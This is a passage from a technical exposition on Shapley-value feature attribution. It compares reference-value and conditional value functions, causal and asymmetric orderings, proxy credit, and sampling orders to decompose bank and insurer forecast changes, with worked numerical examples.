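Kumar and colleagues object to reference values because the credits then depend on outputs that have nothing to do with what the model learned. In their example, an engineer adds a third feature that is always the product of the first two. To find the output when only the first two are known, the rule inserts values of the third from other cases, which almost never equal the product. A dishonest developer can exploit this weakness. They describe work showing that a model can discriminate illegally against real people but behave differently on the artificial inputs used to explain it, so that its credits make it look fair.

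Averaging over consistent cases avoids these inputs, but it requires a conditional distribution for each of the 2ⁿ sets of known inputs. The data rarely contain enough exact matches, so the method needs a second model of how the inputs depend on each other, and that model's errors affect the credits.

The credits also depend on which variables the analyst includes. Kumar and colleagues consider features A and B and an exact copy of B, called C. Suppose A and B add nothing separately and 6 together. Without C, each gets 3. With C, A completes the pair whenever B or C comes before it, so A gets 4 and B and C get 1 each. If B is a protected characteristic, two auditors of the same model could reach different conclusions about B. With reference values, adding a variable the model doesn't read leaves the other credits unchanged. Restricting the orders by causal knowledge can also remove the problem,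 but Kumar and colleagues regard the need for that prior knowledge as a serious limitation.

Some of their objections apply even to independent inputs. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output. For values of 0.1 and 10, the output is 1 and each feature gets ½, although one value is a hundred times the other. They blame additivity, which game theorists have described as mathematically convenient but not innocuous. Their example of a rule without additivity divides the total equally among all inputs that matter. For y = 2x₁ + 3x₂, it would give 2.5 to each input when both go from 0 to 1. It also breaks Young's requirement that an input's credit depend only on its own marginal contributions. The product example shows that equal shares can be uninformative, but it doesn't provide a better division.

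Another objection is that attributions can mislead people who treat them as advice. Suppose a person's score is 2 − (x − 1)², where x varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so the average score is 0. Someone with x = 1 has the highest possible score, and x gets a credit of 2. Raising x further would lower the score, but this person might conclude from the credit that it would help. The warning is sound and applies to any method that explains a change that has already happened. It also matters in practice. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP shows but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use.

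*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes a related objection by showing that an input irrelevant to a prediction can get more credit than a relevant one. An AND model with two independent fair coin tosses as inputs illustrates how an irrelevant input can get any credit at all. If x₁ is 0, the output is 0 whatever x₂ is. But for the input (0, 1), x₁ gets −3/8 and x₂ gets 1/8, because learning that x₂ is 1 before learning x₁ makes an output of 1 more likely. Whether this is an error depends on whether credit should measure what determines the prediction or what moves it away from the average.

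### Explaining the model or the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between the two rules depends on the purpose. They argued that reference values are right for explaining a particular model, and consistent cases for learning about the world from data. They tested this on loan and gene data.

For the loans, they trained a logistic regression to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by credit, then reset up to ten of them, one at a time, to the average. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking based on reference values. This was almost inevitable, because for a linear model with coefficient βᵢ, the credit with reference values is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the feature's average. The model's score falls by exactly this amount when the feature is reset to its average, so the method ranks features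 by the same quantity that the test measures. The result still confirms that an applicant who wants to change this model's decision needs to know which features the model uses.

Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, but simulated the response to a drug as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They trained a Lasso, a type of regression that tends to keep a few genes from each correlated group and ignore the rest. Averaging over consistent cases found more of the 40 genes than using reference values, because it spread credit to correlated genes that the regression had dropped. Credit spreads in the same way in the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where each variable has mean 0 and variance 1 and only x₂ and x₃ are correlated, with correlation ρ. At the input (1, 1, 1), x₂ gets 2 + ρ/2 and x₃ gets 3 − ρ/2, so both get 2.5 when ρ reaches 1.

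Using an Elastic Net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, also allowed reference values to find more of the true genes than they did with the Lasso. Training the Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the conditional averages took six hours. For discovery in linear models like these, a better choice of model may remove the need for the harder value function. Chen and colleagues left open whether this works beyond linear models.

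Giving credit to a variable the model doesn't use can also be useful. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using health survey data on 25,535 people. Their linear model did not include body mass index, but averaging over consistent cases gave body mass index credit because it is correlated with inputs such as waist size. The same method could reveal that a model indirectly uses a sensitive characteristic that its developers removed. Chen and colleagues note that simpler checks of correlation can also find inputs that stand in for the removed characteristic.

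Their reply explains why each rule can be useful but doesn't answer all of the critique. An auditor who wants to explain a model still has to deal with developers who manipulate its outputs on artificial inputs. An applicant may also want advice that is true to both the model and the data, since a change in one feature usually brings changes in others. Chen and colleagues suggest redescribing the inputs as independent factors, so that changing one doesn't create an impossible case. In Ward and colleagues' experiment, these factors could be the sum and the difference of the two features. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) changes only the sum, so there are no hybrid corners and the sum gets all the credit. But this doesn't divide the credit between the original features.

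Researchers still disagree about whether reference values or consistent cases should be the default. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) is the best-known defence of reference values. According to Sarpong and Commey, it argues that averaging over consistent cases confuses association with causation. They contrast it with work on risk management that prefers consistent cases because using reference values tests the model where there are no data. For tabular data, they recommend using reference values by default and discussing consistent cases when correlations between inputs are structural.

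Current software mostly follows the same default. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree models, use reference values unless the user chooses otherwise. It warns that this can exaggerate the importance of correlated variables. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a version that draws each missing input separately. This also breaks the correlations among the missing inputs, which makes impossible combinations even more common. Analysts in its study rated this version the clearest, so clarity is a poor guide to whether the inputs are realistic.

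### Credit for proxies

A related problem affects measures of overall importance, which divide an output's variance across a population among the inputs instead of explaining one prediction. In these measures, an input's marginal contribution is the extra variance it explains. As in the earlier chain of three inputs, a variable can get credit just for being correlated with one that matters.

*Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, from October 2026, gives a simple case in which the output is x₁ and a second input, x₂, has correlation ρ with x₁ but no effect of its own. Knowing x₁ explains all the variance, and knowing only x₂ explains a fraction ρ² of it. Because x₂ gets ρ² when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, its average is ρ²/2, or 0.405 when ρ is 0.9. In another example, the output is x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, where x₁ and x₃ have correlation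 0.9 and x₂ is uncorrelated with both. Averaging over orders gives x₃ about 20% of the total, although its coefficient is a thousandth the size of the other two.

Whether 20% is too much depends on the purpose. x₃ alone is enough to predict a large part of the output. But changing x₃ has almost no effect on the output, so listing it as a major influence would mislead someone who wants to change the result.

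Leaving out one input at a time, which measures what *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls conditional importance, gives no credit to a pure proxy, but it also gives no credit to either of two identical inputs.

The October paper builds on a different rule, proportional marginal effects. The rule starts from the variance that would be lost if a set of inputs were unavailable and all the others were known. It still averages over orders, but gives more weight to those in which these losses stay small for longer. In the example with three inputs, x₃'s share falls from about 20% to 0.00005%. If x₃ has a coefficient of β instead of 0.001, x₁ and x₃ receive credit in the ratio 1 to β² for any imperfect correlation between them. The paper itself contributes a way to estimate these shares from noisy data, by first selecting the inputs that help prediction and then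 dividing the credit among them.

When the output is x₁ and x₂ is a proxy, the rule gives x₁ all the credit at any correlation below 1. At exactly 1, either input can be removed without making the prediction worse, so the rule gives each of them half. The credit changes suddenly because, when two inputs always move together, no number of observations can show which one the output depends on. Finding out requires an experiment, access to the formula, or knowledge of what causes what.

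## Income and travel models: orders restricted by cause

Age affects how much education people have, but not the other way around. Yet half of all orders introduce education before age. In those orders, education gets the credit for any information the two inputs share, and age gets credit only for what it adds. Critics of equal weights argue that putting an effect before its cause makes no sense, and that equal treatment is the wrong premise when variables have different roles in the world.

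In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige argue against symmetry. If missing inputs take values consistent with the known ones, symmetry applies to two inputs that carry the same information about the model's output, usually because each determines the other. The two must then receive equal credit, even if the analyst knows that one is the cause and would rather give it all the credit.

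### Putting causes first

Asymmetric Shapley values are random-order methods, like the weighted averages in the purchase example. To use causal knowledge, the analyst gives zero weight to every order that puts an effect before its known cause and equal weight to the rest. The analyst doesn't need a complete causal graph. For example, knowing only that age comes before education rules out half of the orders. If the analyst has no causal knowledge, every order gets equal weight and the result is the ordinary Shapley value.

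Like other random-order methods, this one gives up symmetry but keeps completeness, additivity and the dummy property. Frye and colleagues say that only random-order methods have these three properties, but this isn't true without the extra condition on the sign of credits.

### A variable that copies another

Suppose x₁ is a fair coin flip, x₂ copies it, and the model outputs x₂. The average output is ½. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, so there is a change of ½ to explain.

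As with the lender's two records of home ownership, reference values give the whole ½ to the input that the model reads, so the credits are (0, ½) in either order, while consistent cases give an average of (¼, ¼) over both orders. With consistent cases, whichever input comes first reveals the other and gets the whole ½, so putting the cause first gives (½, 0).

Restricting the orders can matter even without consistent cases. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) states that the symmetric and asymmetric values coincide when the value function treats inputs as independent, which is true for additive models but not for models with interactions. Suppose the model is XOR, the inputs are two independent fair coin flips, and the output is 1. The expected output stays at ½ until both inputs are known, so the second input gets the whole ½. Both value functions give (¼, ¼) over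 all orders and (0, ½) if x₁ comes first.

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) use XOR to argue against restricting orders. In their example, an analyst adds a zero-strength causal link from x₁ to x₂. The model and the data stay the same, but x₁'s credit falls from ¼ to 0.

The two examples show that putting a cause first can raise or lower its attribution. The cause gains the credit for information it shares with its effects, but loses its share of any contribution that appears only when cause and effect are both known.

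### Changing the value function instead

Causal knowledge can also enter through the value function. Instead of averaging over cases where x₁ happens to be 1, we can ask what the model would output if someone set x₁ to 1 and let the consequences follow. Causal theory writes this as

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

Setting a variable changes its effects but not its causes. Heskes and colleagues call the resulting credits causal Shapley values. Witter and colleagues call them do-Shapley values and use the actual outcome instead of the model's output.

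Heskes and colleagues stress that choosing a value function and choosing the orders are separate decisions, which gives four combinations. For the copied variable, the credits depend on why x₁ and x₂ always match:

| Reason for the match | Consistent cases, both orders | Consistent cases, causes first | Interventions, both orders | Interventions, causes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | ¼, ¼ | ½, 0 | ¼, ¼ | ½, 0 |
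| x₂ causes x₁ | ¼, ¼ | 0, ½ | 0, ½ | 0, ½ |
| A third variable causes both | ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼ | 0, ½ | 0, ½ |

If a third variable causes both inputs, neither has to come first, so restricting the orders has no effect. With consistent cases, x₁ therefore gets ¼ even though setting it would not change the output. With interventions, it correctly gets nothing. If x₁ causes x₂, interventions still leave a choice between (¼, ¼) and (½, 0), because setting x₁ first also changes x₂, but x₁ has no further effect once x₂ has been set directly.

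Heskes and colleagues illustrate that choice with a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, which depends on the season. They compare two days at 13°C, one in autumn and one in winter. With reference values, both days get the same explanation. With the cause first, the season gets credit for the normal temperature at that time of year, and the temperature gets credit for the day's difference from normal. The temperature therefore raises the prediction on the mild winter day and lowers it on the cool autumn day. Averaging over both orders gives the season half as much credit. They cite psychological theories for both choices. According to some, people judge causes by imagining several scenarios, and according to others, people mainly blame the root cause in a chain of events.

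They also split each credit into a direct effect, from changing the input while the distribution of the remaining inputs stays the same, and an indirect effect, from the resulting change in that distribution. In the rental model, all of the season's credit is indirect, so a reader can tell that the model doesn't use the season itself, which they couldn't tell from the total credit alone.

Interventions require more causal knowledge than restricted orders. *shapr* (2025) describes a software package that offers both methods. For either one, the user must supply at least a partial causal order. For interventions, the user must also specify which groups of inputs are confounded, meaning that their correlation comes from a common cause.

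Hidden common causes can also make it impossible to work out the effect of an intervention from observed data. Witter and colleagues prove that it is enough to check for this problem one variable at a time, rather than for every set of variables. This saves a lot of work, but the method still needs a correct causal graph. In their tests on real datasets, they learned the graphs from the data and treated them as correct, so the results show how well the calculation works but not whether the causal explanations are right.

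### The first experiments

Frye and colleagues tested restricted orders with consistent cases. They first trained a neural network on census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. It was right about 85% of the time, compared with 76% for always predicting the more common answer. They used the probability the network gave to the correct answer as the output and averaged each input's credits over many people. The averaged credits therefore divide up the network's accuracy, measured as the average probability it gives to the correct answer.

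The restricted orders for the income model put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight inputs, such as education, marital status and occupation. Only one in 495 orders satisfies this rule. Sex received fairly little credit when all orders counted equally, but under the restriction it received the most of any input, about 3% of the accuracy. It gained credit for what it reveals about marital status, household relationship, occupation and working hours.

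This is useful for finding how much the predictions vary with sex through other inputs, but it doesn't estimate how much sex affects income. Consistent cases measure association, and some of the association here comes from the definitions, since the household relationship categories include "husband" and "wife".

To test for discrimination, Frye and colleagues reversed the causal order. They simulated college admissions in which women mostly applied to the more competitive department, and 62% of men and 38% of women got in. In the first dataset, gender affected admission only through the choice of department. In the second, having an unrecorded referral also helped an applicant, and two thirds of men and one third of women had one. The admission rates were almost the same as in the first dataset, at 64% for men and 36% for women.

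The appendix to *Asymmetric Shapley values* gives the admission probability in the first dataset as a function of test score and department. As printed, the formula gives admission rates of about 62% for women and 38% for men, so a sign or a label is probably reversed. This doesn't affect the logic of the test.

Frye and colleagues trained a network on each dataset and considered only orders in which department came before gender. Gender's credit was the accuracy it added once the network had the department. This credit was zero for the first dataset and clearly above zero for the second, where gender was a clue to the missing referrals. Ordinary Shapley values gave gender credit in both cases, so they could not distinguish the two.

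The other experiments used one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. A network classified them as seizure or no seizure with 98.3% accuracy. If the steps must enter in time order, only one order is possible. With that order, the credits fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while the ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole recording.

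However, most seizures last 30 to 120 seconds, so each recording is an arbitrary excerpt and its early steps aren't special. They get most of the credit because later steps mostly repeat their information. The comparison also changes more than the ordering, since Frye and colleagues used reference values for the ordinary Shapley values and consistent cases for the time-ordered ones.

A time-ordered credit still has a clear meaning, which is the accuracy gained from one more step. The credits up to any step therefore add up to the accuracy available at that point. Frye and colleagues checked this by training separate networks on shortened recordings, and the networks' accuracies closely matched the running totals.

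### Priorities within the permitted orders

A causal order often leaves many possibilities open, and an analyst may have other reasons for preferring some of them. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, by Lee, Liu and colleagues, combines strict rules about which inputs must come first with a weight λ for each input. It builds an order from the end. At each position t, the candidates are the remaining inputs that don't have to come before any other remaining input. Writing C_t for this set of candidates, the probability of an order is proportional to

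∏ λ(input at position t) × |C_t| / Σ λ(k),

where the product runs over all positions and the sum over the candidates k in C_t. A larger weight tends to move an input later. The factor |C_t| ensures that all permitted orders are equally likely when the weights are equal.

Lee and colleagues also used the census data, with a similar network and 12 inputs. They compared the two groups used by Frye and colleagues with a more detailed causal graph of 26 links, such as one from education to occupation. ChatGPT proposed the detailed graph, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that its links are causal. Replacing the two groups with the detailed graph changed the credits noticeably, although the network and the value function stayed the same.

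They then varied one input's weight at a time. Age, sex and race lost credit when they came later, while native country, relationship and occupation gained credit. As the section on AND and OR described, the credit for capital gains first fell and then rose. Its average contribution depends on which of two other inputs come before it:

| Inputs before capital gains | Share of orders, equal weights | Average contribution |
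|---|---|---|
| Marital status only | 39% | 0.0166 |
| Marital status and capital losses | 46% | 0.0181 |
| Neither | 11% | 0.0184 |
| Capital losses only | 4% | 0.0204 |

Capital gains always takes seventh place, the earliest the graph allows, when its weight is very small, which puts it before both of these inputs, and it comes last when its weight is very large. Its contribution is lowest in a common case that occurs at neither extreme, so its credit is lowest at weights in between. Moving a less trusted input later therefore may not reduce its credit.

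Lee and colleagues also divided credit for a classifier's accuracy among eight providers of training data, each with 100 images of handwritten digits. One provider owned the original images, and another copied half of its images from the owner and half from a provider of altered originals. Averaging over all orders gave the copier 0.085, almost as much as the owner's 0.096. Averaging only over orders in which copies and other derived images came after their sources gave the copier −0.003 and the owner 0.527.

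The result resembles the copied-variable example, but here the order comes from a record of who copied whom. The restricted result is much more sensible if the purpose is to pay for new information. The size of the owner's credit still depends on the owner always coming first, because it includes accuracy that other providers' images could also have supplied.

### Car ownership in Paris

The causal order is harder to justify in a study of travel around Paris. In *Paris as a 15-Minute City*, Molnár, Sidló and colleagues (2026) trained boosted decision trees to predict whether people would drive on trips they could make by bicycle. The data contained 24,743 stretches of travel that took under 15 minutes at an average speed below 15 km/h, and 4,313 of them were by car.

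The study compared ordinary Shapley values with values computed under two assumed orders. One order put age, sex and two neighbourhood statistics on income and occupation before car ownership, bicycle ownership, trip purpose and public-transport subscriptions. The other reversed the two groups. Car ownership gained the most credit under the first order, while the credit for bicycle ownership barely changed. The credit for nearby shops and services fell, although they were in neither group.

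It is unclear why car ownership gained credit. Molnár and colleagues say that it gained by coming earlier in the order and that its correlation with other inputs had hidden its contribution. But the order they print puts car ownership later. If the printed order is correct, the gain suggests that car ownership adds more in combination with age, sex or neighbourhood. If car ownership did come earlier, the gain is more likely to come from information it shares with those inputs.

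This uncertainty limits what a planner can learn about car ownership, but the stable credit for bicycle ownership doesn't depend on which explanation is right. Molnár and colleagues present the comparison as a test of how sensitive the explanations are, not as evidence of cause and effect.

### The cost of restricted orders

Restricting the orders can also reduce computation. With 12 inputs, there are 4,096 sets of known inputs to evaluate. If four of them must come before the other eight, only 271 sets can occur. These are the 16 subsets of the first group, plus 255 sets that contain the whole first group and at least one later input.

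Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) show in *Beyond Shapley* that restricting the orders can make an intractable problem easy. They consider data in which one variable influences all the others, which are otherwise independent. For such data, there is probably no efficient way to compute ordinary Shapley values with consistent cases, even if the model reads only one input. If the common cause must come first, its value is already known when the other inputs are added, and given that value they are independent. The problem then reduces to computing ordinary Shapley values for independent inputs, which is quick for models such as decision trees.

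To find an input's credit in more general causal trees, Companeetz and colleagues group the orders that place the same inputs before it. A simplified version of Child, a standard test network, has 741 billion permitted orders but an average of only about 2,003 groups per input. Their program found all the groups in less than a second.

The exact method requires a tree in which each variable has at most one direct cause, and even then the number of groups can grow quickly. For other graphs, the credits are estimated by sampling permitted orders. In the Child network, 1,000 samples gave an average relative error of about 8%, with the largest relative errors for very small credits. The results are encouraging for sparse graphs, but dense graphs would still be difficult, and finding the expected outputs may take much longer for models other than decision trees.

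### Who chooses the order?

An analyst who chooses the causal order can pick one that supports a desired conclusion. For the copied variable, claiming that x₂ causes x₁ moves all the credit from x₁ to x₂. A lender could make its model seem to rely less on sex by putting sex after marital status and occupation. Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal relationships would cancel the benefits of their method, and they advise asking an expert to verify the assumed relationships.

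An expert can't completely settle which order to use, because the right order also depends on the question. Frye and colleagues put causes first to explain income and effects first to test for discrimination. The second choice assumes that it is fair for the department to affect admissions. Someone who thinks the university unfairly steers women towards competitive departments would put gender first, and gender would then get credit in both datasets. That person could agree with Frye and colleagues on every causal link and disagree only about which influences are fair.

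Following the true causal order can also have odd results when a model predicts a cause from its effects. *cc-Shapley* (2026) compares two causal chains. If X influences M and M influences the outcome, X comes first and gets credit for what it reveals about the outcome. If the outcome influences M and M influences X, M comes first and X adds nothing. For example, if an infection causes inflammation and the inflammation causes a fever, the fever would get no credit in a model that detects the infection, because the inflammation is already accounted for. That attribution would not help a doctor who can only measure the patient's temperature.

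Defenders of restricted orders reply that equal weights are an assumption too. Lee and colleagues point out that averaging over all orders treats the inputs as interchangeable. For the copied variable, this gives half the weight to an order that reveals the copy before the original. An analyst who knows which variable is the copy has no reason to weight the orders this way.

This reply shows that the ordinary average isn't neutral, but equal weights still have the advantage that nobody can adjust them after seeing the credits. An analyst who uses a causal graph can usually choose from many plausible ones. Analysts can reduce this advantage by fixing the order before they calculate the credits and publishing their reasons for it.

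They can also test how much the order matters. Lee and colleagues added or removed one link at a time in their census graph. Most changes shifted the credits as a whole by less than 5%, but a few links mattered much more and would need careful checking. A simpler test is to find each credit's range across all orders, because no choice of nonnegative weights can take the credit outside that range. For the copied variable, each credit can be anywhere from 0 to ½, so the causal direction decides the result.

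The strongest evidence for an order comes from dates or records of copying. The evidence is much weaker for marital status and working hours, which may influence each other. An analyst can leave the order of such a pair unrestricted and still require age to come before both.

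## Bank loss forecasts: grouping inputs and sampling orders

Large US banks regularly forecast their credit losses, both for the Federal Reserve's review of their capital and for their own accounts. When the forecast changes from one run to the next, risk managers have to explain why. In their August 2026 paper, Mei and Lin list five kinds of input that may have changed: the loan file, the economic scenario, the models, business assumptions such as planned lending, and adjustments that managers make by judgement. Few of these have a causal order like that of age and education, so a bank that replaces the old inputs one at a time usually has to choose the order itself. Each combination of old and new inputs it tests also requires another run of the forecasting system.

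*Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, a companion paper by the same two analysts, gives a small example. A model predicts sales of 16 units at $2, or $32, but actual sales are 10 units at $1, or $10. Starting from the prediction and correcting the price first attributes $16 of the $22 gap to the price and $6 to the volume. Correcting the volume first attributes $12 to the volume and $10 to the price, so the order determines which error appears to contribute more to the gap. The $6 interaction term goes to whichever input is corrected first. In the earlier examples it went to the input that changed last, because those walks ran in the opposite direction, starting from the baseline.

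### How much the sequence matters in practice

Neither paper measures this for a real bank. The posted version of the August paper has no text under its results, discussion and conclusion headings, so it supports the method but gives no evidence of how well the method performs. The companion paper reports computing times but doesn't divide up the losses of an actual portfolio.

Insurers have published real figures. According to *On the decomposition of an insurer's profits and losses* (2021), they regularly use the same procedure, called a waterfall after the charts that display it. In *Profit and loss attribution*, Flaig and Junike (2023) applied it to a ten-year US corporate bond held by a European investor from 2003 to 2022. The bond's value in euros depends on the interest rate, the credit spread (the extra yield investors demand for the risk of default) and the exchange rate, so the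 three can be changed in six orders.

With quarterly steps, the amount attributed to the exchange rate for 2022 varied by 1.9% of the bond's face value, depending on the order. With monthly steps, the average range over the twenty years was 0.4% for the exchange rate, 0.3% for the interest rate and 0.2% for the credit spread. Measuring each factor separately from the baseline left 2.4% unexplained in 2020. These gaps are modest in most years but large enough in some to change a report's conclusions about currency risk.

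After averaging over orders, the results no longer depended on the sequence, but they still depended on the length of the steps. For 2022, the exchange rate's average credit varied by 1.0% of face value across annual, quarterly, monthly, weekly and daily steps. Results from monthly and daily steps never differed by more than 0.2%, so Flaig and Junike consider monthly steps sufficient for this bond.

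In another example, changing the inputs in one order hides a risk completely. In 2003 the S&P 500 rose from 880 to 1,110 points while the dollar fell from 0.95 to 0.79 euros. A European investor who owned the index had hedged the currency risk on the original 880 points, but not on any gain. If the exchange rate changes first, the hedge covers the whole holding, and the attribution assigns no effect to the exchange rate. If it changes second, the fall in the dollar costs the investor 0.16 euros on each of the 230 unhedged points, or 36.80 euros.

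The average is therefore a loss of 18.40 euros from the exchange rate and a gain of 200.10 euros from the shares. Flaig and Junike instead print 20.45 and 161.25 euros, which makes the currency loss look like a gain. These figures also add up to the correct total of 181.70 euros, but they don't follow from the paper's own formula. The mistake shows that a correct total is weak evidence that the division is correct, though it doesn't affect their point that a single sequence can miss a risk.

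### The cost of running every corner

With k inputs, an exact average takes 2ᵏ − 2 runs in addition to the two endpoint runs. That is 30 runs for five inputs, 1,022 for ten and more than a million for twenty. If each run took an hour, ten inputs would take one machine about six weeks. Mei and Lin point out that running several machines at once shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work.

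The count matters less when a hybrid is quick to compute. The companion paper divides the gap between predicted and actual losses among three models, which predict prepayment, default and the loss on each default. Running the models is slow, but the bank has already stored their predictions, and a hybrid only combines these with actual outcomes. The calculation therefore takes one or two seconds for 40,000 loans over 24 months. But for a change in the loan file or the scenario, the models have to run again on new data.

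Additivity also reduces the work. *Sequential decompositions at their limit* (Junike, Stier and Christiansen, 2022) considers a set of benchmark portfolios for European insurers, with about 71 instruments and 47 risk factors. Each instrument depends on at most three factors, so it has at most six orders. An analyst can divide each instrument's gain separately and add up the credits, which takes at most 71 × 6 = 426 walks. The paper compares this with the 47! orders of the whole portfolio, about 2.59 × 10⁵⁹. Counting corners is a fairer comparison, because a program can reuse them. There are at most 71 × 8 = 568 valuations of single instruments, against about 141 trillion corners for the portfolio. If the portfolio is a sum of such instruments, the credits are exactly the same as those from dividing the whole portfolio's gain at once.

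### Hybrids that cannot run

Some corners in a bank's forecast produce no output, whereas even unrealistic corners produced one in the classifier with correlated inputs. Mei and Lin give three reasons: a new model may need data in a format that the old loan file doesn't have, the loan records of two years may be impossible to match, and a manager's adjustment may be valid only for one economic scenario. A hybrid can also run but make no economic sense.

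One recommendation is to merge inputs that can't change separately. For example, a new model and the data format it requires would become one input with one credit. This removes the impossible case of running the model without that format, but nobody can then tell how much of the credit belongs to the model. Merging too many inputs also hides large interactions between them.

Sometimes a missing value can be filled in. The actual loss on a default, for example, exists only for loans that defaulted. For the others, the companion paper uses the model's prediction as the actual value. This doesn't change the total actual loss, because these loans lost nothing. But it makes the prediction and the "actual" value equal, so the method assigns no credit or blame to the model of losses on default for any loan that did not default.

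The companion paper also adapts the logarithmic division from the purchase example, which needs no hybrids. Actual default indicators are often 0, which has no logarithm, so the paper replaces each 0 with a tiny number such as 10⁻¹⁵. This changes the total loss by at most about a dollar, but the credits then depend on the number chosen. For a loan that neither defaulted nor prepaid, the default model gets slightly more than the whole gap, and the prepayment model gets a small negative credit that shrinks towards zero as the number gets smaller. Integrated gradients would also take less computation than running every corner, but there is no meaningful straight line from one version of a model's code to the next.

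### Sampling orders

If the model can run on the hybrids but there are too many of them, a bank can draw B orders at random, with every order equally likely on each draw. For each order drawn, the program switches the inputs from old to new one at a time and records each input's marginal contribution. It then averages each input's contributions over the B orders. The expected value of this average is the input's Shapley value.

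Four draws for the purchase cost might look like this:

| Order drawn | Amount | Price | Rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| amount, price, rate | 1 | 55 | 30 | 86 |
| price, rate, amount | 18 | 44 | 24 | 86 |
| rate, amount, price | 1.5 | 82.5 | 2 | 86 |
| price, amount, rate | 12 | 44 | 30 | 86 |
| Average of the sample | 8.125 | 56.375 | 21.5 | 86 |
| Standard error | 4.2 | 9.1 | 6.7 | |
| Average over all six orders | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 | 86 |

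The sample satisfies completeness exactly because each walk does. The rate's credit is nevertheless too high by more than 6, so the exact total gives no indication of how accurate the division is. For that, Mei and Lin use the standard error, which estimates how much an average would typically vary from one sample to another:

standard error = √[Σ (C_b − C̄)² / (B(B − 1))],

where C_b is the input's credit on walk b and C̄ is its average over the B walks. The error shrinks with the square root of B, so halving it takes four times as many walks. Mei and Lin suggest sampling until the standard errors fall below thresholds fixed in advance. They also advise keeping the random seed and a list of the orders, so that an auditor can repeat the calculation.

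With k inputs, each walk passes through k − 1 hybrids. If the program doesn't reuse any corners, sampling takes as many runs as the exact calculation after about 114 walks with ten inputs, or about eight walks with five. Sampling therefore helps little with five broad groups of inputs. It becomes worthwhile with about twenty inputs, where 100 walks need at most 1,900 runs instead of 1,048,574.

Kernel SHAP, another method that Mei and Lin discuss, samples individual corners instead of whole walks. It fits a weighted linear regression in which each input has one coefficient, and requires the coefficients to add up to the total change. A corner with s inputs switched has the weight

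(k − 1) / [C(k, s) × s × (k − s)],

where C(k, s) is the number of ways to choose s inputs out of k. With all the corners included, the coefficients are the exact Shapley values. The runs don't depend on each other, which makes them easier to schedule, but a small or unbalanced sample can make the regression unstable.

Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, derive a formula for the approximate size of Kernel SHAP's sampling error and show that the error also shrinks with the square root of the sample size. In a test with four inputs, the formula was already accurate for 256 draws. But sampling is unnecessary in that case, because four inputs have only 14 hybrid corners.

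### Pairing an order with its reverse

Following each sampled order with its reverse is a simple way to reduce the error. In the purchase example, the order amount, price, rate gives those inputs credits of 1, 55 and 30. The reverse order gives the amount 18, the price 66 and the rate 2. The averages are 9.5, 60.5 and 16. For the price and the rate, these two orders already come much closer to the full average than the four independent draws did.

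Each interaction term goes to whichever of its inputs changes last, so reversing the order gives a two-input term to the other input. Averaged over the two orders, each input gets half the term, as in the Shapley value. So if no interaction involves more than two inputs, a single order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values, however many inputs there are. Mayer and Wüthrich prove this result, which had already appeared in the manual for the SHAP software. For twenty inputs, the two orders require 38 runs instead of a million.

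One walk assigns a three-input term to the last of the three inputs, and the other assigns it to the first. Averaging the two walks gives the first and last inputs half the term each and the middle input nothing. In the purchase example, the three-way term is 5.5, so the amount and the rate get 2.75 each and the price gets 0, when each should get 1.83. These differences are the whole error, about +0.92 each for the amount and the rate and −1.83 for the price.

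| Pair of orders | Amount | Price | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| amount, price, rate and its reverse | 9.5 | 60.5 | 16 |
| amount, rate, price and its reverse | 9.5 | 63.25 | 13.25 |
| price, amount, rate and its reverse | 6.75 | 63.25 | 16 |

The three pairs cover all six orders, so their average is exact. If two pairs give different credits, at least one interaction must involve three or more inputs, and the bank needs to sample more orders. Agreement between a few pairs is encouraging but doesn't prove the credits are correct, because the pairs may have the same errors.

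In this example, most of the variation between orders comes from terms that involve two inputs, so pairing each walk with its reverse reduces the error a lot. The standard error of the price's credit is about 1.6 with 100 independent walks and about 0.18 with 50 pairs, which also make 100 walks. To estimate the error of a paired sample, an analyst should apply the formula to the averages of the pairs. Treating the walks as independent would greatly overstate the error here, because a high credit in one walk tends to go with a low credit in its reverse.

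A bank can also produce a pair of opposite orders from a single sequence. Changing the inputs from new back to old in that sequence passes through the same combinations of inputs as changing them from old to new in the reverse sequence. In the sales example, starting from the predicted inputs and changing the price first is equivalent to starting from the actual inputs and changing the volume first. An analyst who already has a conventional walk can therefore repeat the sequence starting from the other run's inputs and average the two results, which takes k − 1 more runs.

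Kernel SHAP also benefits from pairing each sampled corner with the corner where exactly the other inputs are switched. *PolySHAP* (2026) shows that the plain regression then gives the same credits as one with an extra term for every pair of inputs. Mayer and Wüthrich still prefer sampling whole orders, because paired orders keep an additive structure in the model that the paired regression can lose.

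Junike and colleagues have a stronger result for investments whose value changes continuously. They show that, as the time steps become infinitely short, averaging one order with its reverse gives the same result as averaging all orders. This holds for any sufficiently smooth pricing function if no two risk factors jump at the same moment, because interactions among three or more factors are too small to matter over a very short step. In the life-insurance model of *A General Surplus Decomposition Principle in Life Insurance* (2021), all the orders agree in this limit, so one order is enough. A bank that compares two forecast runs can't rely on either result, because its loan file and model versions switch in one step, with no intermediate values.

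### Grouping related inputs

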